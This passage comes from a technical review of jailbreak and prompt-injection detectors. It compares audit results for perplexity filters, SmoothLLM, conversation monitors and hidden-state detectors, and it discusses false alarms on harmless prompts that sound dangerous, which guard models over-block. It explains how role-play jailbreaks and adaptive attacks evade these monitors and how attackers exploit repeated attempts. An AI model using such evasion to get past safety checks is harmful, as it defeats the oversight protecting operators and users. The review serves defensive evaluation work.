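| Phi-4 | 24% | 11% | 38% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52% | 49% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 11.53% | 15.17% | 42.10% | 13.82% |

Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 single-message prompts, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the four, but it was the most vulnerable model to attacks spread over several messages.

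### A filter that never fired

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested the perplexity filter at five thresholds on each of the 600 combinations of prompt and model. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. Those 346 include repeats, because each combination was tested five times, and there were about 69 successes at each threshold.

They conclude that the attacks have perplexity at or below that of harmless prompts, so no threshold could work. The lack of alarms doesn't establish this by itself, because a filter would also raise none if the attacks had somewhat higher perplexity than harmless prompts but were still under the lowest threshold tried.

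Studies that scored harmless text alongside the attacks give better evidence. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested an attack that splits a forbidden request to an image generator across several messages. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 400 flagged safe prompts about as often as unsafe ones, or more often. At a threshold of 1,000, it missed over 80% of the unsafe ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the planted financial documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1, so the ranking was reversed, with genuine documents usually scoring as more suspicious than planted ones (AUROC 0.197).

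The audit's perplexity column also shows roughly how noisy its success rates are. A filter can only block prompts, yet attack success on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the filter on. The rise must come from randomness in the models' answers or from mistakes by the judge, a language model called Llama Guard 3. Three people checked a subset of the judge's labels. The 13-point fall on Phi-4 may have the same cause. This noise affects the success rates but not the finding that the filter never fired.

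### Altered copies that keep the meaning

SmoothLLM, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, did no better. With ten copies and 10% of characters changed, mean attack success rose from 13.33% (80 of 600 attempts) to 15.17% (91 of 600). This difference could easily be due to chance.

On Phi-4, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% (p ≈ 0.03). Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy suggest that typing errors disturb the wording that the model learned to refuse, while leaving the request understandable. The vote could also contribute, since it favours attacks that survive most of the changes.

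SmoothLLM may not have made Phi-4 more vulnerable, though. The audit compared 30 pairs of model and defence without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the attack success rate on Phi-4 fell almost as much under a perplexity filter that flagged no prompts. The safer conclusion is that SmoothLLM didn't protect these models from these prompts.

### A monitor that missed most successful attacks

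The third defence scored each message in a conversation for harmfulness and added up the scores with CUSUM, the running sum that CPD Online applies to entropy within a single prompt. A rising total was supposed to stop the conversation before the model gave a harmful answer.

Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of those, or 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474, a false alarm rate of 15.1%.

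The term "false alarm" is misleading here, because these conversations seem to be failed attacks, which an operator might well want to know about. The audit doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users. The two rates show that an alarm was no more likely when an attack succeeded than when it failed. The differences between models support this. The monitor flagged over a quarter of the attacks on Gemma 4, which resisted most of them, but only an eighth of the attacks on DeepSeek-R1, where most succeeded.

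This was also the auditors' own version of the monitor. The original design checks the accumulated conversation after every message but doesn't specify how to combine the evidence, so Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy chose CUSUM. They scored half the conversations with keywords and half with a language model, and the published rates combine the two. The original monitor reportedly had a 93% success rate on its own benchmark, where the individual messages were more openly suspicious. The audit therefore shows that this version fails on quieter attacks, but not how much of the failure comes from the scorers.

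### Nothing odd to find

All three defences failed for much the same reason. Each checks for a side effect of how an attack was built: a stretch of improbable text, a string that stops working when a few characters change, or a steady rise in suspicion. In a role-play jailbreak, the harm is in what the text means. The sentences are fluent, small changes leave the meaning intact, and each message can be polite even if the conversation as a whole leads to something dangerous.

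Results from another defence in the audit support this explanation. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, aiming to remove any adversarial suffix and expose the plain request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy deleted up to half of each prompt, 198 tokens on average. In all 1,800 records, the filter classified every shortened version of a prompt the same way, so there was no sign of a separate adversarial part at the end.

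The audit didn't include an entropy detector. CPD Online would probably miss most role-play jailbreaks too, since Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that plain malicious requests have about the same entropy as ordinary ones. But a long, elaborate persona might shift entropy in ways a short request doesn't, so this prediction needs testing. The audit's exact rates also may not carry over to other fluent attacks, because its 100 prompts come from a single collection with many personas and fictional scenarios.

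### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for uses the same vocabulary as a shoplifter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use the term "pseudo-malicious prompts" for prompts like this, which have harmless intent but contain words associated with crime, violence or abuse.

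They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested the detectors on 500 GCG attacks and 500 pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models and filters refuse too much.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | A second language model's judgement | 99% | 4% | 55% |
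| HSF | Hidden states at the last layer | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| Gradient Cuff | Slope of the refusal rate | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a "refusal" direction | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| SaP | Whether a hidden state falls in a learned safe region | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| MTK | Nearest reference prompts at each layer | 95% | 5% | 2% |

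False alarms were sharply higher on pseudo-malicious prompts than on ordinary ones for only about half of the seven existing detectors, although Zhang and colleagues say this happened with most of them. HiddenDetect's rate barely changed, and SmoothLLM and SaP flagged slightly fewer pseudo-malicious prompts than ordinary ones. Gradient Cuff's rate more than doubled, probably because models refuse borderline questions inconsistently.

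MTK, Zhang and colleagues' own method, ranks a set of harmless and harmful reference prompts at each layer by how close they are to the new prompt. It flags the new prompt if the ranks of the nearest harmless ones follow an unusual pattern. MTK had an advantage in this test because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were pseudo-malicious. Zhang and colleagues tried to offset this advantage by adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data. SelfDefend's false positive rate fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection. SaP's fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 41%.

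The comparison includes no perplexity or entropy detector. A perplexity filter should do well on these prompts, since most are plainly worded questions and the filter does not flag words for their alarming meaning. Jain and colleagues set their threshold so that plainly worded harmful requests would pass, so harmless ones with the same vocabulary should usually pass too. Not every entropy measure has this advantage. The trend in entropy at inner layers ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones with similar topics and phrasing.

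Detectors can take meaning into account without raising many false alarms, though their false alarm rates vary a lot. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web pages, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 flagged 19–28% of harmless pages, compared with 4–5% for Opus 5.5. A much smaller model trained for the task flagged 1–7% and had a higher F1 than all three.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that Llama Guard blocked nearly every harmless prompt from the hard part of OR-Bench. A Llama 3.1 model handled only 2.6% of them correctly with the guard filtering prompts and 13.6% without it, so the guard can't be responsible for most of the failures.

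### Harmless text that looks strange

Statistical detectors have more trouble with harmless text that is unusual in form, such as code, formulas, misspellings and languages that the scoring model knows poorly. Measured false positive rates for these categories are scarce. For example, Alon and Kamfonas included 10,000 requests about Python code among their harmless prompts but didn't give a separate error rate for them.

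SPD has the clearest figures for code. Before its training data included code, it flagged about two-thirds of coding prompts on Vicuna but almost none on Llama 2, so the false positive rate for code on one model is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

The same is true of perplexity on ordinary English instructions. Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter, with thresholds set by the same rule, flagged 2.7% of them when Falcon computed the perplexity and 11.1% when Vicuna did.

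The most useful data on other languages come from tests in which Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts for their high perplexity. About half were multilingual questions.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts, relative to fluent attacks | 15-token perplexity window, false positives / AUROC | CPD Online, false positives / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 37% / 0.81 | 29% / 0.84 |
| Twice as high | 49% / 0.73 | 20% / 0.89 |
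| Three times as high | 99% / 0.67 | 18% / 0.90 |

The 99% figure depends on the choice of threshold, but AUROC, which doesn't, still falls steadily for the perplexity window while rising for CPD Online. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that the harmless prompts are hard to predict throughout, so their entropy doesn't shift partway as it does when an adversarial suffix begins.

These are averages over the tested languages except Swahili and Finnish, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues excluded because of extreme effects from the way the tokenizer splits them. Speakers of such languages may be the most likely to trigger false alarms. The paper recommends checking false positive rates separately for each language and subject area.

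Alon and Kamfonas found that some one-word messages, such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", had no defined perplexity. GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, and a single-token message has no earlier tokens. These messages make sense only as replies, so a filter could avoid the problem by scoring them together with the earlier conversation.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a modest false positive rate can overwhelm a detector when attacks are rare. If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of all prompts, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, the share of flags that are right is

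$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The next table gives the result for a detector that catches 80% of attacks.

| Attacks as a share of prompts | Precision, 10% false positives | Precision, 1% false positives | Precision, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 4.2% | 26% | 78% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |

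When attacks are rare, a detector with a 10% false positive rate produces mostly false alarms, even though that rate looks tolerable with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 0.1% are attacks. If the detector catches 800 of the 1,000 attacks, it also flags 99,900 harmless prompts, which is about 125 false alarms for every attack caught. A flag makes the odds of an attack eight times higher, but they remain low because so few prompts are attacks.

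The 4.2% is the share of attacks in the larger stream that Alshaalan and Rodrigues built. They chose it to resemble real chat logs, where they put the share of toxic and unsafe messages at 3–10%. Most toxic messages probably aren't jailbreak attempts, and fewer still would contain an optimised suffix, so the share of prompts that a detector like CPD Online is designed to catch may be far lower. The 0.1% in the table is an illustration, not a measured rate.

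For half the flags to be right at that rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, the operator would need about 3,750 harmless prompts to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. CPD Online's main benchmark has 1,012 harmless prompts for each model, and Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds on 200.

A filter aimed at a narrow kind of attack can have a low false-alarm rate. The filter that Alon and Kamfonas trained on perplexity and length flagged roughly one in 26,000 harmless prompts. If that rate held in deployment, about 96% of its flags would be correct even with only one GCG attack per 1,000 prompts. It would still miss the role-play jailbreaks, and it could raise many more false alarms on a service with a different mix of harmless prompts.

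The mix of harmless prompts matters because an average false positive rate can hide a group of users who trigger most of the false alarms. If 5% of a service's harmless prompts contain code, a detector that flags 62% of those and 2% of the rest would still have an overall false positive rate of 5%.

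## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Some hand-written jailbreaks happen to get past statistical filters, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for such prompts deliberately. A catch rate of 99% describes only the attacks in the test set, but a real attacker can send different ones and may need only one to work. A filter stops a determined attacker only if every prompt that succeeds against the model also scores above the threshold.

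Perplexity and entropy detectors have no such guarantee. Their value against an informed attacker depends on how many successful adversarial prompts score like harmless ones and how hard those prompts are to find.

### How overlap limits a detector

Let $P$ be the distribution of a detector's scores on successful attacks and $Q$ the distribution on harmless prompts. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event:

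$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Scoring above the threshold is one such event. Its probability is the true positive rate under $P$ and the false positive rate under $Q$, so for any threshold

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This bound is best known from research on detecting AI-generated text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a version for AUROC and constructs a case that reaches the limit:

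$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

Here is a made-up example in which an attacker changes tactics to lower the scores:

| Score | Harmless prompts | Ordinary attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| High | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The total variation distance from the harmless prompts is 0.50 for the ordinary attacks and 0.15 for the adapted ones. A filter that flags only high scores catches 60% of the ordinary attacks but 20% of the adapted ones. Flagging medium scores too would catch 55% of the adapted attacks, but it would also flag 40% of the harmless prompts. For the adapted attacks, no threshold can raise the detection rate more than 15 percentage points above the false positive rate, and AUROC can't exceed about 0.64.

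*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) objects to the pessimistic reading of this bound. The paper assumes that real and generated content always differ by some minimum amount, which would keep detection possible. That assumption may be reasonable for content that nobody is trying to disguise, but an attacker who knows the detector is trying to shrink the difference.

The bound also lets us use a detector's catch and false alarm rates to infer a minimum distance between attack and harmless scores. CPD Online, the detector that adds up entropy shifts along a prompt, caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts with matched perplexity, so the total variation distance between the two sets of scores was at least 0.55. An attacker who adapts will produce different scores, and the old results don't set a minimum distance between those scores and the harmless ones.

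Attacks that overlap with harmless prompts on one score may still be detectable by other means. The limit also depends on the population of users. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that earlier work on this limit assumed a single, known distribution of human writing. A service's harmless prompts come from many kinds of users, so a score might separate attacks fairly well from everyday questions but poorly from prompts that contain pasted code.

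### One success in many attempts

Even when the overlap is tiny, an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of successful attacks pass the filter by chance, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent attacks passes is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This is 63% for 100 attacks and 95% for 300. These counts include only attacks that would have worked on the unprotected model, so an attacker whose prompts often fail anyway must send more prompts.

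Real attempts are rarely independent. A search that produces 100 similar suffixes will probably produce 100 similar scores. In the extreme case, 1% of forbidden requests might always get through and the rest never would. Repeating one request 100 times would then still give only a 1% chance of getting through.

Repetition can also help the defender, because many prompts from one source provide more evidence than a single prompt. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if one sample from each of two sources gives a total variation distance of $\delta$, then $n$ independent samples from each give a distance of at least

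$$1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

For the adapted attacks in the example above, $\delta$ is 0.15, and about 270 prompts would raise the distance to 0.9. By then the attacker may well have succeeded, and mixing in harmless prompts would make evidence accumulate more slowly.

An operator can react sooner by counting flags. Suppose the filter catches 99% of attacks and the operator suspends an account after five flags. Each account has about a 5% chance of getting an attack through before it is suspended, so an attacker would need about 14 accounts for an even chance. But at a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless user would also collect five flags in about 500 prompts, so the operator would need to count flags relative to the number of prompts an account sends.

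*Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a tracker that lowers the threshold for a source after several of its prompts score just below it. In its one scripted test, the normal threshold was 0.7. After ten prompts from one source had scored 0.65, the system blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63 but let through a prompt with the same score from another source.

These measures depend on the attacker probing the live service. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test prompts privately and send only the one that passes. For example, the GPT-2 models used in several perplexity filters are public. A tracker's record of past attempts is harder to copy because it exists only on the operator's system, but an attacker who sends a single prompt gives the tracker no earlier attempts to count.

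### A perplexity filter against an informed attacker

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) replaces the vague goal of preventing harm with an exact one, that the model must never write the word "purple". This removes arguments about what counts as harmful, so any failure must come from the defence itself.

The researchers trained three models to avoid the word "purple", which worked on ordinary questions but failed against optimised suffixes. They then added input defences, including a perplexity filter based on Alon and Kamfonas's proposal. The table shows how often the trained model and filter together kept "purple" out of the answer.

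| Model | Ordinary GCG suffixes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 24.2% |

The filter separated the ordinary attacks from natural prompts perfectly. Against the adaptive attack, the ranking reversed, and nearly all the adversarial prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt. The filter was vulnerable because it averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, and any such average dilutes the signal from a suspicious part.

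Kim and colleagues' result doesn't quite support their conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack. If nearly all the attacks scored below every natural prompt, a filter that also rejected unusually low perplexity would have caught them. A windowed filter might have caught them too, since the strange text was still in the prompt. But an attacker who knew about either change could adapt again. The filter's perfect result on ordinary suffixes didn't show how well it would work against someone who knew about it.

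Similarly, paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it stopped at least 99.6% of the ordinary attacks on each model but only 10–38% of adaptive ones.

Kim and colleagues argue that input filters don't measure exactly what the defender wants to prevent. When the forbidden output is the word "purple", searching the answer for that word solves this problem. Real harm is much harder to check for. Researchers use one classifier to judge harmful answers, for example, but it rejected 64% of a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

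### Signals inside the model

An attacker might find it harder to control a model's internal state than a text's perplexity. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had full access to the model and the detector. They again set the thresholds for about 5% false positives, and measured false positive rates of 3% to 9% in the test.

The four existing detectors use hidden states or gradients, not entropy. MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) is Zhang and colleagues' own method. The last two columns give their estimates of how often an attack both succeeded and escaped detection.

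| Detector | Ordinary GCG caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive caught, Vicuna | Succeeded undetected, Llama 2 | Succeeded undetected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

The joint rate averaged 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna across the four existing detectors. Three of them had caught over 70% of ordinary GCG attacks on Llama 2, so their earlier success depended heavily on the attacker ignoring them. Entropy detectors might do better or worse, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do much better, because an attacker with a copy of the model can compute entropy as easily as the signals these four use.

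Zhang and colleagues calculate the joint rate by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses, which is correct only if success and evasion are independent. For MTK on Llama 2, 72% of attacks succeeded and 24% escaped detection, so the true joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna it could be between 3% and 15%. The comparison still holds because even the upper ends of these ranges are far below the other detectors' rates.

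### A detector that kept working

At each layer, MTK ranks its 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's. If the three closest references are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the nearest harmless reference has rank 4. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless references to reduce noise.

Doing this at every layer gives a sequence of ranks. Harmless prompts tend to keep low ranks throughout. Jailbreaks tend to start near the harmful references and move towards the harmless ones in later layers, sometimes switching back and forth. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks because its outlier detector is trained only on harmless sequences and flags those that look unusual.

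An attacker has to make the whole sequence look normal, not just one layer. Ranks also change in jumps, so a gradient-based search can't target them directly and has to use a smoother substitute. This makes evasive prompts harder to find but doesn't rule them out. Methods that try out changes and keep the best ones don't need gradients.

Zhang and colleagues ran 27 versions of the adaptive attack on Llama 2 and emphasise that MTK caught 85% of attacks on average, but several versions hardly ever jailbroke the model. A real attacker would choose the best version rather than one at random. By their formula, the best version succeeded undetected 19% of the time, slightly more often than the one in the table. That is still a strong result for MTK compared with the other four detectors, but an attacker with several attempts per request could do considerably better.

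### Can success and evasion conflict?

A detector is most likely to hold up against an attacker who knows how it works if it relies on a signal that the attack needs in order to succeed. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a signal in prompt injection. An injection has to make the model treat part of a document as an instruction. If the model's internal state shows that an instruction is present, an attacker may be unable to hide the signal without making the injection fail.

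PIShield runs a simple classifier on the hidden state of the last token at one layer. The classifier was trained on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with injected instructions. It flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average and missed 1.4% of injections. The method worked on several models trained to follow instructions, but no layer worked well in a model without that training. This fits the idea that the classifier detects when the model recognizes an instruction.

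Zou and colleagues then attacked the detector with full knowledge of it, using four sets of 100 injections. It missed 2% in one set and none in the other three. They suggest that the attacker's two goals may conflict, because changes that made the model obey also made the injection easier to detect.

This is encouraging, but the search was much shorter than GCG usually runs, and the published results give only the miss rate, not how often the adapted injections worked. A failed search may mean that the two goals conflict, or that the search was too weak to reach either. The detector is also prone to false alarms, since manuals, recipes and work emails legitimately contain instructions.

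Defenders usually design these tests themselves and may stop once the attack they thought of has failed. The designers of another detector, JBShield, reported that it withstood attacks modified to evade it, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that it did not withstand a better-informed attacker.

### Does combining signals help?

*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that evading several independent signals at once is harder than evading a stronger version of one signal. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% get past all three when attackers aren't trying to evade them.

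Combining detectors also raises the false positive rate. If three detectors each have a 5% false positive rate and their errors are independent, blocking every prompt that at least one of them flags gives a combined rate of about 14%. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 1.7%, and would then miss more attacks.

A bigger problem is that multiplying miss rates assumes the attacker picks prompts without regard to the detectors. An informed attacker searches only among prompts that pass all of them. Adding a detector can shrink that set but never enlarge it, so the argument for combining detectors is partly right. How much an extra detector helps depends on whether passing one makes it harder to pass another.

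Many statistical signals probably don't conflict in this way. Ordinary, fluent prose tends to pass filters for perplexity, character entropy and strange token lengths together. Compression might be an exception. In Creanga and Dinu's comparison, machine-written text was easier for GPT-2 to predict but harder for gzip to compress. The difference in compression was small, though, so a filter would have trouble using it.

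The evidence from *Beyond Pattern Matching* is limited. It tested two of its detectors against attacks rewritten to evade them:

| Detector | Original attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to known attack phrases | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Change of writing style | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Full system, on the attacks adapted to the style detector | Not reported | 20 of 20 |

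The full system's perfect score is weak support for combining signals, because the attacks in that row were adapted only to the style detector. For the other detectors, this was an ordinary test. One of them, a trained classifier that takes meaning into account, caught all 20 attacks by itself. Without it, the system caught 14. The author acknowledges that a proper test would adapt the attack to every layer, and leaves that to future work.

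Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that their adaptive attacks got past every detector they tested, even when the detectors were combined.

### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

Research on adversarial images offers a theoretical reason for doubt. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting a manipulated image is closely related to classifying it correctly, although one might expect detection to be much easier.

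Suppose a detector either labels an image or rejects it as manipulated. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ around a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. The theorem turns this detector into a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ and must label every image.

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
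2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and use that label instead.

For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 4 and suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by 2. Every image within 2 of the altered one is within 4 of the clean one, so the detector either rejects it or labels it correctly. The clean image is among these images and the detector accepts it, so the search must find at least one accepted image, and any it finds will have the right label. The search could take impossibly long, so this classifier is only theoretical.

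Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. This doesn't prove the claims false, since robust classifiers might be easier to build if they can be slow. But most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to beat them, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

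The theorem doesn't transfer directly to prompts. Its proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps of length 2 can never take you further than 4. The number of edits between two texts satisfies this, so one could state a version of the theorem for small edits. But jailbreaks aren't limited to small edits. An attacker can add a long suffix or rewrite the whole request as a story, and a distance large enough to cover such changes would also cover requests with a completely different meaning. Whether two prompts have the same harmful purpose is closer to what a defender cares about, but there is no agreed way to measure that as a distance.

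The comparison would also need well-established results for robust text classification, like those Tramèr had for images. But the same suspicion applies to text. When a simple statistic seems to solve a problem that much more elaborate methods haven't, the most likely explanation is that the test was too easy.

### Which entropy and chaos detectors remain untested?

Perplexity filters have faced attackers who knew about them. For the entropy and chaos measures, the published experiments mostly used attacks designed for some other purpose:

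| Method | Attacks in its own experiments |
|---|---|
| CPD Online | Suffixes aimed at the model, and in some cases at perplexity filters or LLaMA Guard |
| Entropy trends at inner layers (Nikolenko and colleagues) | Fixed datasets of harmful requests |
| SENTRY | The same jailbreak wrapper for every request to a given model |
| Semantic turbulence (Rahman) | Ten jailbreaks |
| Lyapunov exponents of images | Attacks aimed at the image classifier |

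None of these experiments tested an attacker who tries to keep the detector's score low. Lyapunov exponents for prompts haven't been tested even against attackers who don't adapt.

Sensitivity methods have a somewhat better record. In their survey of earlier detectors, Zhang and colleagues credit SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff with some resistance to adaptive attacks, but they didn't include either in their own adaptive test.

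### What a fair test would report

Researchers should check for each prompt whether the attack both succeeds and passes the detector, and report how often this happens, instead of multiplying the average success rate by the average evasion rate. They should also fix the threshold in advance and report false positives at that threshold on realistic traffic, including code, other languages and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Otherwise, a detector can look robust because it flags nearly everything.

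A test should report the attack's success rate along with what the attacker knows, how many queries the attack uses and how many attempts it gets per request. Plotting success against the number of attempts would show whether the detector stops attacks or only delays them. Averaging over several attacks understates the risk, since the attacker can use whichever works best.

Two control experiments would make a failed attack easier to interpret. Researchers could check that the attacker's search can jailbreak the model when there is no detector, and that it can lower the detector's score when the prompt doesn't have to jailbreak the model. If the search can do each separately but not both together, that is evidence that the two goals conflict. If it fails either control, it was probably too weak to test the detector.

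Nasr and colleagues recommend testing defences with several kinds of attack, including attacks by people who know how the defence works. On selected defences and tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. They also warn that automated judges of harmful output can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

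Even if no attack in a test succeeds undetected, the test doesn't show how often untried attacks would succeed. Releasing the detector's code lets other people try them.
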